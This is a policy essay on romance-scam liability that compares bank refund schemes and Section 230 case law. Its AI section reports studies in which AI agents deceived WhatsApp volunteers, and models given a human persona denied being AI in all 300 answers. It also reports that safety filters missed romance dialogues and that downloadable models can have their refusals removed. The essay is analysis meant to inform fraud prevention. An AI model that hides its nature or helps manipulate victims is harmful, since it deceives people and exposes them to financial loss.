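*PNC Bank Loses Bid for Release From Suit Over Fraud* (Toutant, 2026) reports Maas's allegations that he stayed on the phone to a scammer throughout the first visit, and that the employee who served him asked no questions but remarked that gold was a good investment. PNC argued that it owed him no duty of care and that the Uniform Commercial Code displaced his negligence claim. Maas's lawyer replied that the employee's remark had created a fiduciary duty, a duty to act in the customer's interests. On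 18 June 2026, Judge Aldo Russo agreed with the lawyer and refused to dismiss the case.

It's hard not to sympathise with Maas on those facts, but the remark about gold is a poor basis for a general rule. If the remark created the duty, banks could avoid liability by telling staff to process payments and say nothing, when scam victims need staff to speak up. The rule would also rarely help someone like Carol, who pays from her phone and never meets an employee. The stronger complaint is that PNC's staff ignored obvious signs of manipulation that Treasury guidance tells banks to look for. It is still unsettled whether that alone can make a bank liable.

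Better fraud detection may make such claims easier to prove. In *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk*, the lawyers Gilfix and Gicqueau expect recorded alerts to shape disputes over what a bank knew before it released a payment. If a bank's software flagged Carol's third transfer and its staff released it anyway, the bank would be in much the same position as Match with its flagged accounts, but Section 230 would not protect it.

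### Should a bank pay if it did nothing wrong?

Solveig Singleton of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to this in principle in *Be Wary of Making Banks Liable Without Fault for Scams* (2026). She discusses a recent case under the 1978 Act about whether a bank must cover the loss when a scammer tricks a customer into giving the scammer access to the customer's accounts. She argues that consumer protection laws should protect consumers from bad actors, and that making a bank pay when it took proper care doesn't punish a bad actor.

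Other opponents stress the practical effects. National Taxpayers Union's *Stop Blaming Banks and Big Tech* argues that scams depend on human emotion, which software cannot perfectly detect. The American Bankers Association, which supported Citibank's appeal, predicts in the ABA Banking Journal (2025) that banks facing near-strict liability for wires would impose strict limits, raise fees or stop offering online wires. Groups representing smaller lenders add, in Independent Banker's *Bill Targeting Financial Fraud Would Increase Scams*, that community banks are less able to absorb the losses and would have to restrict who can open an account.

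The usual reply is that the law should put a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, to give them a reason to avoid it. Public Citizen's *Should banks bear the burden of Zelle scams?* applies this to payments that a customer authorised because of a scam. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the bank deserves to pay. Moneyness (2023), a blog about money, applies the same argument to Canadian banks. It says that a victim panics, while a bank has her financial history and computers that run all day, and would look harder for scams if its profits depended on it. The blog accepts that everyone else would pay higher fees and face more obstacles.

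The British results support the reply, at least for scams in general, because the worst firms improved the most. They also suggest that the bankers' predictions are too pessimistic, since the total refund bill hardly changed. But an American bank that had to refund a million-dollar wire, without a cap like Britain's, might well stop offering wires online.

There's also a practical argument against requiring victims to prove fault. Two years after the scam, Maas has only established that his case can proceed. A victim who lost $2,000, the typical amount for an American romance scam, couldn't afford to find out whether her bank had been careless. Most victims can use a right to a refund only if they don't have to prove what the bank's software detected.

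The objection is more convincing when the bank had no realistic chance to notice anything wrong, as with a single ordinary payment to a new recipient. NCLC's *Fraud in Focus* (2025), consumer-advocate testimony that calls for stronger protection, also warns that overaggressive fraud algorithms can shut innocent people out of their own accounts. Australia, Singapore and the EU have each tried to divide the loss among several industries and have kept some form of fault requirement for most scams.

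### Australia's Scams Prevention Framework

Australia has the only one of the three schemes that plainly covers romance scams and can make a platform compensate the victim directly. Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework Act in February 2025. It applies to industries that the government designates, beginning with banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms. Each designated firm has six duties:

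- have policies for dealing with scams, which a senior officer must certify every year
- take reasonable steps to prevent scams on its service
- take reasonable steps to detect them, and to identify the customers they affect
- report what it learns to the regulator
- take reasonable steps to disrupt scams it suspects
- give customers a way to report scams and complain, and join an outside body that can decide the complaint

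Several of these duties begin when a firm has reasonable grounds for suspicion. The American Romance Scam Prevention Act, by contrast, requires nothing until a dating service has banned someone. If an Australian platform flagged Mark's account, it couldn't lawfully do nothing for weeks while it decided how to respond. The Australian Act also protects a firm from being sued for blocking an account or holding a payment for up to 28 days while it investigates, if it acts in good faith and proportionately. This suits romance scams well because a platform can suspend a suspicious account before it reaches a decision, and an honest member gets the account back within a month.

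For the more serious breaches, a court can fine a company up to about A$50 million or three times what it gained, whichever is greater. If the court can't work out the gain, it can use 30% of the company's turnover during the breach. For lesser breaches, the maximum is about A$10 million, three times the gain or 10% of turnover. The fines go to the government rather than to victims.

A victim who wants compensation complains to one of the firms and, if that fails, to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), an ombudsman that already handles complaints about banks. AFCA is meant to deal with the bank, the telecoms company and the platform in one case, so the victim doesn't have to work out first which of them failed her. The government can issue guidelines on how firms should split the cost. If the victim goes to court instead, each firm pays only the share that the judge decides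 reflects its responsibility, so she can't recover the share of a firm that has collapsed.

Suppose Carol lived in Australia and had met Mark on a social network. The network ignored three reports that he was a fraudster, and her bank should have questioned her after the second transfer of £5,000. The network's failure contributed to the whole £30,000 loss, but the bank's contributed only to the last £20,000. AFCA might reasonably make the network pay for the first £10,000 and split the rest equally between the two companies, so the network would owe £20,000 and the bank £10,000. Carol could recover at most £20,000, all from her bank, if only the network had taken reasonable steps, and nothing if both companies had.

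That last possibility is the main complaint about the Act. Consumer groups such as CHOICE had campaigned for the British approach. Under the Australian approach, somebody has to establish what "reasonable steps" required and whether each firm took them, and the firms hold nearly all the evidence. A detailed code for each industry would help, because AFCA could check a firm's conduct against it. But a company can also treat the code as the limit of what it has to do.

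AFCA has already had to decide how far a scammer's manipulation excuses the victim. Under an older code on electronic payments, customers are liable if they voluntarily disclose their passcodes. In a ruling that Firstlinks quotes, a panel found that a customer hadn't disclosed his passcode voluntarily because a scammer posing as the bank had created so much urgency, and it made the bank reimburse him. A romance scammer manipulates people just as thoroughly, although more slowly. A panel that reasons this way seems unlikely to blame Carol for falling in love, although the ruling doesn't cover payments that victims make themselves.

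The Act's duties apply only once the government has designated an industry. At the end of 2025 the government was still consulting on the designations and codes, so it is too early to know how AFCA will divide losses. The platforms it planned to designate were social media, direct messaging and paid search advertising. A dating app might count as direct messaging, since its members message each other, but naming dating apps explicitly would be better.

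Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre counted A$2.03 billion in losses for 2024, nearly 26% less than the year before. The country had neither the new Act nor any general duty to refund during that time, but its banks and telecoms companies were adding checks and blocking more calls and texts. The fall was larger than Britain's 21%, which is a reason not to credit Britain's whole fall to compulsory refunds.

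### Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework

Singapore's scheme, in force since 16 December 2024, avoids arguments about shares by making one company pay everything. It gives banks and telecoms companies a short list of duties and then checks them in order:

1. If the bank failed any of its duties, it pays the whole loss.
2. If the bank met its duties but the telecoms company failed one, the telecoms company pays the whole loss.
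3. If both met their duties, the victim bears the loss, though she can still take a complaint to the financial ombudsman or to court.

The bank comes first because it holds the customer's money. Its duties are specific enough that an investigator can check most of them from its records. After someone sets up a new digital security token (the app or device that approves payments), the bank must wait 12 hours before allowing high-risk changes to the account. It must alert the customer to outgoing payments in real time, and provide a 24-hour reporting line and a "kill switch" that lets her freeze the account. Since June 2025, it has also had to block or hold payments that would take more than half the money out of an account within 24 hours, if the account held at least S$50,000.

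The telecoms company must block text messages that display a sender's name unless they come from authorised distributors, and it must filter out any text messages containing links known to be malicious.

This is much easier to apply than the Australian test. A victim needs to know only whether the alert arrived, not whether the bank's systems were reasonable overall. But the results can be arbitrary. A bank that fails to send one alert owes the full amount even if the telecoms company delivered the fraudulent text, while a bank with poor fraud detection owes nothing if it performed every duty on the list.

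The scheme covers only phishing, in which a scammer impersonates a real organisation online, gets the victim to enter her login details on a fake site, and uses them to make payments she didn't authorise. It excludes payments the victim authorised herself, so it doesn't help victims of romance or investment scams. The government excluded these payments because it wanted people to keep some responsibility for their own payments, but this worry about moral hazard hardly applies to romance scams. Platforms pay nothing under the scheme.

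Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, instead lets the police order banks to restrict the account of someone they reasonably believe is about to send money to a scammer. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it five times. They are supposed to issue an order only when persuasion has failed, and the customer can ask for access to money for living expenses.

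The law is evidently aimed at victims who refuse to believe the warnings. It could have saved most of Carol's money if her family had gone to the police after the first transfer. But it lets the police stop an adult from spending her own savings for up to six months because they think she has misjudged her boyfriend. It also relies on somebody else noticing the scam, but many romance scam victims keep the relationship secret.

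### The EU's new payment services regulation

European banks already have to refund unauthorised payments quickly. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) summarises a ruling of 15 October 2026 about a Polish woman who was selling something online. A supposed buyer sent her a link to a fake version of her bank's website. She entered her login details there, and he used them to take about €700. Her bank refused to refund her because it thought she had been grossly negligent.

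The court held that the bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer herself of fraud and reports them to the authorities. After refunding her, the bank can try to recover the money, but it has to prove that she was grossly negligent. Getting the refund first matters to a victim who needs the money for rent. The ruling doesn't help Carol, because it concerns only unauthorised payments.

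The EU's new payment services regulation goes somewhat further. The European Parliament and the member states' governments reached a provisional deal on it in November 2025, but victims can't rely on it yet because it applies only after a long transition period. Under the deal, a bank must refund a payment that a customer authorised if a fraudster tricked her by posing as her bank, provided she reports the fraud to the police and tells the bank. The bank must also cover losses caused by its failure to put the required fraud checks in place, such as checking that the recipient's name matches the account.

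Because the scammer claims to be an engineer called Mark and not a bank, Carol would get a refund only if her bank had fallen short on its own checks. A missing name check would be a weak argument, because she trusted Mark. She would have a stronger argument if the bank had failed to monitor her account for unusual payments.

Under the deal's most original provision, a platform that is told about fraudulent content and doesn't remove it must repay a bank that has refunded the victim. This adds a repayment duty to the notice and takedown rule in the Digital Services Act. The victim claims from her bank and doesn't have to sue the platform, and the bank has the lawyers and records to pursue the platform.

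Critics expected the idea to set companies against each other. The Centre for European Reform's *Is the EU taking the right approach to APP fraud?* argued that banks would report too much to platforms without proper enquiries, because each report would improve their chance of passing on the cost. Finextra's *Tackling scams requires a team effort* (2024) called the Parliament's earlier version a "honeypot" for scammers.

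Banks may over-report, and platforms could respond by deleting honest people's accounts. But platforms' failure to act on valid reports looks like a worse problem at present, given how Meta reportedly handled such reports from its users. The platform is also liable only if the content was fraudulent and the bank paid a refund, which limits what a bank can gain from careless reports.

For romance scams, the bigger weakness is that a platform owes nothing unless a bank has first refunded the victim. Banks will rarely have to refund romance scam victims, so platforms will rarely have to repay a bank, however many reports they ignored. As with any notice and takedown rule, the report would also come too late for Carol, though it could protect Mark's next victim. To cover romance scams properly, the EU would have to extend the banks' duty to refund or let victims claim directly from platforms.

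### The schemes compared

The table assumes that Carol lives in each place, pays from a bank there, and sends the equivalent of £20,000 to domestic accounts and £10,000 abroad.

| Law | Who pays the victim | Trigger | Is fault needed? | Do platforms pay? | What Carol recovers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Electronic Fund Transfer Act | Her bank | Someone else made the transfer without her authority | No | No | Nothing |
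| UK reimbursement requirement | Her bank, which recovers half from the receiving firm | A scammer tricked her into a transfer within Britain | No, but her own gross negligence can defeat the claim | No | £19,900 |
| Australian Scams Prevention Framework | Whichever designated firms failed | A firm broke its duties and this contributed to her loss | Yes | Yes, if designated and at fault | Anything from nothing to £30,000 |
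| Singaporean Shared Responsibility Framework | Her bank, or else the telecoms company | Phishing led to a payment she didn't authorise | Yes, a breach of a listed duty | No | Nothing |
| EU payment services regulation (not yet applied) | Her bank | She didn't authorise the payment, the scammer posed as her bank, or the bank lacked required fraud checks | Only in the last case | They repay the bank if they left reported fraud online | Probably nothing, unless her bank's checks fell short |

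## What does AI change about romance fraud?

AI can now carry on most of the conversation in a romance scam, and may do so better than a human beginner. Scam compounds use it every day, mostly to help their workers write messages, though a few operations have begun to automate the conversations. AI companies detect some of this use in their customers' chats, but they have less evidence than a dating site or a bank, and none when scammers run downloaded models on their own computers.

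### A week of conversation with a machine

In the most direct test so far, Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat on WhatsApp for a week with two strangers. The volunteers thought the study was about how people form relationships online, and didn't know that one of the strangers was an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The other was a person from the lead researcher's university who had six hours of training. Both followed a seven-day plan drawn from scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversation platonic.

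Afterwards the volunteers filled in questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner. They trusted the AI more overall (p = 0.007, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about seven times in a thousand). The gap was clearest for emotional trust, but the gap in how reliable each partner seemed was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The volunteers also sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages.

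On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app that stood in for a scammer's fake investment platform. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human persuaded 18% (about four).

There are three reasons to treat that gap with caution. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, each with a different pretext, so some volunteers may have preferred one of the apps. The human partners were also beginners, whereas workers in scam compounds practise for months under threat of punishment. Finally, the study required volunteers to talk to each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, while real targets can stop replying.

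The experiment is good evidence that AI can win a stranger's trust and keep it for a week. It is much weaker evidence that AI would beat an experienced scammer, and whether someone installs a free app is a poor guide to whether they would send £20,000. However, the models are old, and current ones would probably do better.

After the researchers told the 22 volunteers that one of their partners had been an AI, 20 correctly picked which one. The researchers attributed this to hindsight, since nearly all the volunteers who had doubts during the week had talked themselves out of them. But guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so the AI must have left some clues. A warning that a match might be a machine could therefore help, though it would help Carol less than it helped the volunteers, because she had no human partner to compare with "Mark".

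### Why safety filters missed the scam

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether the AI companies' safeguards would hinder romance scams. They gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a human persona and asked each model in five different ways whether it was an AI, repeating each question 20 times. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the model was an AI.

The researchers then tested three filters that developers can add to their products to catch harmful content. Because they couldn't ethically send real victims' conversations to outside companies, they generated 250 week-long dialogues and had human experts review a sample. Meta's filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams but only 2% of the romance dialogues. OpenAI's flagged 18.8% of the romance dialogues, but for the wrong reasons, such as classifying a bit of affectionate teasing as harassment. The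 researchers read what the filters had flagged and found that none of the three had correctly detected a romance scam.

The test was a little unfair. The dialogues stopped before anyone asked for money, and the OpenAI and Google filters are designed to detect abuse rather than fraud, so they missed every tax scam too. Still, romance scams are hard to detect because no single message in the trust-building stage is objectionable. Gressel and colleagues suggest analysing whole conversations for a suspicious progression, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments. That might work if the AI wrote the entire conversation, but in the compounds they studied, senior staff take over to extract the money, so the AI company may never receive the most incriminating messages.

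### The cost of replacing the workers

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that the main obstacle to full automation was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than a commercial model. That may no longer be true. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) measured the cost of running romance scams with AI agents in a simulated online environment. The most advanced models' safeguards worked, and very small models couldn't run the scam on their own. But mid-sized models that anyone can download were open to misuse, and they cut the cost of a scam by more than 90% compared with human labour.

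A simulation can't establish how many real people would pay, and criminals care more about profit than cost. Suppose a scam compound spends $100 per target on human workers and would spend $10 on an AI agent. The agent would save $9,000 over 100 targets, but the compound would be worse off if the agent lost one $10,000 payment that a human worker would have secured. This is presumably why insiders expected to keep experienced people for the final stage even after automating the rest.

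The advanced models' safeguards held in this experiment, yet compound workers use ChatGPT every day. The difference is probably that the experiment asked the models to run a whole scam, while a worker typically asks ChatGPT to translate a friendly message or suggest a reply.

### What scammers use AI for now

Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI between late 2024 and 2025, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish their writing and draft replies. Some compounds were testing ways for one worker to handle several victims at once, but nobody described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The researchers found the insiders through charities, survivor networks and contacts in Southeast Asia, so they may not be typical of romance scammers elsewhere.

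Eric Huber, an investigator at TD Bank, gave much the same account a year later. At a security conference in August 2026, he showed some of the software that compounds use, including a tool that suggests the next reply to a victim. According to SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026), he stressed that these tools don't automate the scam but "help some poor person do the scamming".

AI companies' reports include a few operations that went further. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described a Cambodian network that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. Its members prompted ChatGPT by hand for some material and also ran an automated chatbot, a combination OpenAI called unusual. According to Sophia (2026), in *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers*, OpenAI thought the network probably defrauded hundreds of people a month.

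Anthropic found that a China-based operation had used AI to help build more than 20 dating apps and fill them with invented members. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* gives Anthropic's figures of over 4,700 AI personas, at least 25,000 people who talked to them, and about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. That is at most about 94 messages per person on average, enough for a conversation rather than a burst of spam. No honest dating site was involved that could have banned the personas or warned the victims.

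These cases show that automated romance fraud exists at scale, but they are a poor guide to how common it is. A company can report only the misuse it catches on its own service. Anthropic also says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones.

### The 370% rise

British police figures seem to offer a better measure. The 2025–26 assessment by Report Fraud, the national reporting service, recorded a 370% increase in reports in which AI was "actively identified as an enabler to the fraud", as quoted in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the security think tank RUSI. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, also found that scams involving AI had risen by almost 400% in a year, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment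 scams rise nearly 400%* (2026).

Neither figure is specific to romance scams, and neither directly measures how much criminals use AI. The police count a case only if a victim reports the fraud and somebody recognises that AI played a part. Suppose 400 people a year report frauds that involved AI. If 5% of them realise it, the police will count 20 cases. If 23.5% realise it the next year, the police will count 94, a 370% rise with no change in criminals' use of AI. Criminals almost certainly did use AI more, but the public has also heard a great deal about deepfakes, and the count can't separate the effect of greater use from that of greater awareness.

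The count also misses cases, perhaps most of them. A victim may notice that a face on a video call looks wrong, but Carol has no way of knowing that software wrote Mark's messages. As the tools improve, fewer victims will notice anything, so the number of reports that mention AI could fall even as scammers use it more.

Total romance scam figures avoid this problem, since victims can report a scam without knowing how the scammer worked. These figures have risen much more slowly. Lloyds Banking Group received 24% more reports of romance scams in the year to August 2026 than in the year before, according to Hits Radio's *Surge in reports of romance scams among Gen Z*. The average loss fell by 20%, to £4,078, so the total amount lost barely changed. In the United States, the FBI's figure for romance scam losses, which includes scams with and without AI, rose 38% in 2025.

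If AI had made romance scams several times more common, these totals should have risen faster, although many recent victims haven't yet realised that they are victims. In the Lloyds figures, reports from people aged 18 to 24 rose by 59%, which does fit a change in whom scammers target. Scam compounds have traditionally dropped targets who look poor, because weeks of conversation take too much labour. If AI removes nearly all of that labour, a student with £500 becomes worth pursuing. But this is one bank's data, and SmarterArticles' *Romance Fraud Targets Gen Z* (2026) points out that reports can also rise because victims feel less ashamed to come forward, and that a large percentage rise among young people may represent few actual cases.

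### What an AI company can detect

An AI company's best evidence of fraud is what its customer types. A dating site can compare thousands of accounts and collect complaints about each one, as Match Group's detection systems are supposed to do, and a bank knows where the money goes. The AI company may have the scammer's own instructions, which neither of them has. If a customer asked for help convincing someone that his contact overseas needed money, and mentioned that the contact didn't exist, the fraud would be obvious.

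Most requests are ambiguous. Someone who asks for a warm reply to a message from a woman in Leeds could be a scammer, a shy man or a novelist. A scam operation's other requests tend to be clearer signs of fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably based in the Cambodian border city of Poipet, that ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated the police. Its members used ChatGPT to write romantic messages, but also to forge passports and legal notices, make a fake cryptocurrency trading screen, and keep records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines.

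Even so, OpenAI began investigating only after a lead from WhatsApp. It banned the accounts and passed its findings to other companies and the authorities. It couldn't say how much the victims had lost, but it inferred from the scammers' messages that they might have contacted hundreds of people, some of whom reportedly lost thousands of dollars.

An AI company can refuse a request or close an account, but it usually can't warn the victim, because it might have only a first name and the messages the scammer pasted in. A dating site has the victim's email address, and the victim's bank can hold the payment. The most useful step for an AI company may therefore be to report the scam to these companies, if it has enough detail for them to identify the scammer's accounts. Looking harder for scammers would also intrude on honest users, because the company would have to scan many of their intimate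 conversations.

Carol's case involves two AI companies, and the persona service is probably better placed to catch Mark. It has his account, his payment details and the character he designed, and it could notice if that character was courting a dozen women at once. The larger company that supplies the language model may receive only messages from all of the service's customers mixed together. Since the service exists to play invented characters, a made-up life story wouldn't stand out among them.

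The timing of these checks matters as well. In "When Trust Attracts Fraud: AI and Trust Arbitrage" (2026), quoted by SmarterArticles, the economists Xieyu Yin and Fenghua Wen argue that "trust can attract fraud when it delays verification". Their abstract model of sellers and markets isn't evidence about dating, but the idea carries over easily. Carol put off checking Mark's story because she trusted him, which made it worthwhile for him to spend two months earning her trust before he asked for anything. If AI makes that trust easier to earn, safeguards that wait for the victim to become suspicious will fail more often. A bank's automatic check on an unusual payment doesn't depend on the victim's suspicion, at least until the bank asks her to confirm the payment.

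### Models that anyone can download

This monitoring works only if the scammer's requests pass through an AI company's computers. Some developers instead publish their model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can then run the model themselves, so the developer doesn't receive the conversations and has no account to close. The developer can train the model to refuse to help with fraud before releasing it, but users can retrain their copies to remove the refusals, and the developer can't recall those copies.

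In a case outside romance fraud, a consultant used Claude to help build a mass surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned his account, which ended his access to Claude for design and engineering work but did not affect the finished system, because it ran on local models. A scam operation could likewise use a commercial model to write its software and a downloaded one to talk to victims.

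Insiders at scam compounds told Gressel and colleagues that managers forbade them to use Chinese AI services for fear of government surveillance. A downloaded model would remove that worry. Compounds will probably move towards such models as commercial providers get stricter, since *Cheap Date?* found them usable for romance scams and far cheaper than workers. Some compounds employ AI specialists who could presumably handle the switch.

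Monitoring by AI companies is still of some use. In the interviews, 30 of the 34 insiders said that workers reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Compounds evidently thought access was worth some trouble, and each ban presumably adds to that trouble. But monitoring may move scammers to other models instead of stopping them, much as some British scams seem to have moved to payments abroad. Monitoring would work best against scammers who, like Mark, subscribe to somebody else's service. The persona service could monitor its customers even if it ran on a downloaded model. When a compound runs its own copy, only the dating site, the messaging service and the banks are in a position to notice the scam.

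## Does immunity for hosting cover a company whose AI helps write the deception?

Immunity for hosting probably does not cover a company whose AI wrote the false part of the message. Section 230 protects a company that hosts or delivers a scammer's words, and it should still protect one whose software only tidies them up. American judges have begun to make this distinction in lawsuits over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. So far they have decided only whether those cases could continue. In the best-known case, the investors got past Section 230 but soon lost for another reason.

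### The material contribution test

The test comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, a 2008 Ninth Circuit decision. Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people who wanted one. It made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and say what they would accept in a housemate, mostly by choosing from menus. Fair housing groups sued, arguing that this was illegal housing discrimination.

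The court held that Section 230 didn't protect the questionnaire. The site had written the questions, required the answers and used them to decide which listings people saw, so it had helped to develop the allegedly illegal content. But the site also had a blank box for additional comments, where some users typed openly discriminatory demands. It published whatever they wrote there, and the court held that it was immune for those comments.

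A company loses its immunity for hosting if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct". Helping someone publish or making money from the publication isn't enough. Eric Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* describes Zenon v. Google, a 2024 case in which a New York court held Google immune even though it had taken payment for an allegedly deceptive advertisement and done nothing to remove it.

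A company can also contribute without writing anything. EZ Lynk ran a kind of app store for car software, including programs that defeat emission controls. The US government alleged that EZ Lynk recruited the makers of those programs and worked with one of them in early testing, about two years before the store opened. In August 2025 the Second Circuit held that these allegations were enough for the case to continue. Goldman objects that every app store works with developers to make their apps run properly. His objection is reasonable, but the ruling would matter to a persona service that sought scammers as customers.

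### The Meta advertising cases

The first of these cases was Forrest v. Meta. Scammers had used the image of Andrew Forrest, an Australian businessman, to promote sham cryptocurrency investments. Forrest said that Meta's tools mixed and matched the pictures, text and audio that advertisers supplied, and adjusted the result to what viewers were most likely to respond to. In June 2024 Judge Casey Pitts, of the federal court for the Northern District of California, refused to dismiss the case because he thought there was a genuine factual dispute over how far Meta had decided what the advertisements looked like.

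On 24 March 2026 another judge of that court, Richard Seeborg, ruled on two more cases, Bouck v. Meta and Suddeth v. Meta. Both concerned "pump and dump" schemes, in which scammers persuade people to buy an obscure stock and then sell their own shares at the inflated price. Advertisements led people to WhatsApp groups, where fake advisers told them to buy Chinese penny stocks.

The Bouck plaintiffs were investors who had fallen for the scheme. Some advertisements showed Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, apparently promoting a trading group. The investors said they had lost more than $300 million when the share price fell from $7.90 to 15 cents. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), they alleged that the scammers had used three Meta tools:

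- Flexible Format chooses which of the advertiser's images and other material to show, in what layout, and where on Facebook or Instagram.
- Dynamic Creative combines the advertiser's images, videos, text and audio into different versions for different viewers.
- Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to write new versions of the text, alter the images and add buttons, such as a link to a WhatsApp group.

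Advantage+ Creative weakened Meta's defence the most. A Reuters journalist had asked it for an advertisement about making 10% weekly returns. It repeated his phrase and added lines of its own, including an invitation to "start earning steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool wouldn't have written such things without a scammer's prompt, but said the language was "still the creation of Meta". He let the investors continue with claims for aiding and abetting fraud, negligence and unjust enrichment.

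The plaintiffs in *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026) were financial professionals whose names and faces scammers had used in false advertisements. They alleged that the scammers had uploaded the advertisements and Meta's systems had delivered them to the people most likely to respond, but they didn't allege that Meta had helped create the advertisements. Judge Seeborg held that finding an audience for someone else's lie merely facilitates it, so Section 230 barred most of their claims. He gave them 21 days to file an amended complaint.

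Neither ruling established what Meta's software wrote, and the scammers in both cases may have used the same tools. Seeborg had to assume that each complaint was true, and the plaintiffs in the two cases alleged different facts. Meta also had the burden of showing that Section 230 applied, so the Bouck investors needed only to allege facts that might defeat that defense.

That would have been hard to prove at trial. The Reuters experiment shows only what the tool can do, not what it did for these scammers. The investors counted at least 86 variations of the Subramanian advertisement, but changing the background or layout doesn't make an advertisement more deceptive. The main lie was that she endorsed the group, and the scammers presumably thought of that themselves. In Suddeth, Seeborg attributed the decision to fake an endorsement entirely to the scammers. To win, the investors would probably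 have needed Meta's records of what the scammers typed and what the tool added.

Tushnet's *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) warns that the Bouck ruling "should be raising flags in a lot of boardrooms". But the ruling came from a trial judge, so it doesn't bind other courts. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, also say its effect depends on whether other courts follow it.

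### The June ruling and the cases since

Seeborg dismissed Bouck on 11 June 2026. The same day, *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout* (Pape, 2026) reported that a judge had let the fraud claims over the Subramanian advertisements proceed. The article was describing the March ruling in Bouck, and there was no separate case about the Bank of America executive.

The June order, *Bouck v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), rests on a 1998 law that bars large state-law class actions over false statements that lead people to buy or sell nationally traded securities. Meta argued that if its AI had written false statements that led the investors to buy shares, this was a securities fraud case. Seeborg agreed, so the same allegation that had overcome Section 230 immunity in March brought the case within the 1998 law.

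The dismissal leaves the investors free to try again under federal securities law, but in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), Goldman doubts that they will. They might have to show that Meta was the "maker" of the false statements, meaning that it had ultimate authority over them. In Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* (2026), the law professor Seth Oranburg argues that a platform whose AI assembles the advertisement may have that authority. But the scammer decided to run the advertisement and paid for it, which is a strong argument that he had that authority.

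In July another judge of the same court dismissed two similar suits for the same reason. They involved nearly $30 million in losses, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*.

The Suddeth case has gone no better for the plaintiffs. *How to Survive a Section 230 Defense* (Smith, Mottahed and Fisher, 2026) suggested that the plaintiffs could use Bouck as a guide when they rewrote their complaint. *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they instead dropped their claims about the advertisements and conceded that the impersonation had happened only in encrypted WhatsApp chats. The concession strengthened Meta's Section 230 defence, because users had written the chats. At a hearing in August, Seeborg called Meta's arguments "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

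The 1998 law shouldn't stop a romance scam victim. Carol bought no shares, and the law restricts class actions, not individual claims. The cryptocurrency romance-baiting victims think they are buying isn't a nationally traded security either. A class action that three Americans filed in 2026 may be a better test of the Bouck argument. They allege that Meta actively helped to create, place and target advertisements for fraudulent crypto projects (Kitson, 2026, *Meta sued over crypto fraud*).

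### Is generated text the company's own?

The argument that the company is an author of the deception starts with the statute, which withholds immunity from anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the content. Content can therefore have two authors, and a company doesn't gain immunity just because the scammer was one of them. If Mark asks a chatbot for an excuse and it invents a shipment stuck in customs, that detail came only from the chatbot. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it doesn't cover generated text, although courts don't have to follow what legislators say decades later.

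A court in Munich reached a similar conclusion under German law. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had wrongly linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps. The court found that none of the pages Google linked to made that connection, and it treated the summary as Google's own content, according to Techdirt's *liability* page. Germany has no Section 230, so the ruling doesn't directly affect American law. The same reasoning would easily apply there, though, because no outside author had made the false claim.

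The counter-argument is that a model writes only when a user prompts it, and it learned to write from other people's text. On this view, it rearranges information others have provided, much as a search engine does when it shows extracts from web pages.

The best precedent for this is Carafano v. Metrosplash (2003), in which someone had impersonated an actress on a dating site, partly by choosing from answers the site had written. The Ninth Circuit held the site immune because the user had chosen which answers to give. Meta relied on this case in Bouck, but Seeborg distinguished it because the plaintiffs said Meta's tool had generated some of the false statements itself.

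His distinction is sound. A menu of answers is harmless until someone uses it to describe a person falsely, but a model writes its answer after the user has said what he wants. The point about training data is even weaker. People also learn to write from other people's text, and nobody attributes their letters to the writers they have read.

Some positions lie between these two. Goldman suggests Bouck could mean that Section 230 covers text a model repeats from its sources or its user, but not new text. A second approach would depend on who supplied the falsehood. A model's rewording of the user's lie would stay protected, but a lie the model invented would not. A court could also look at who controls the sending, and protect a draft that the user reads and decides to send, but not a message the software sends by itself.

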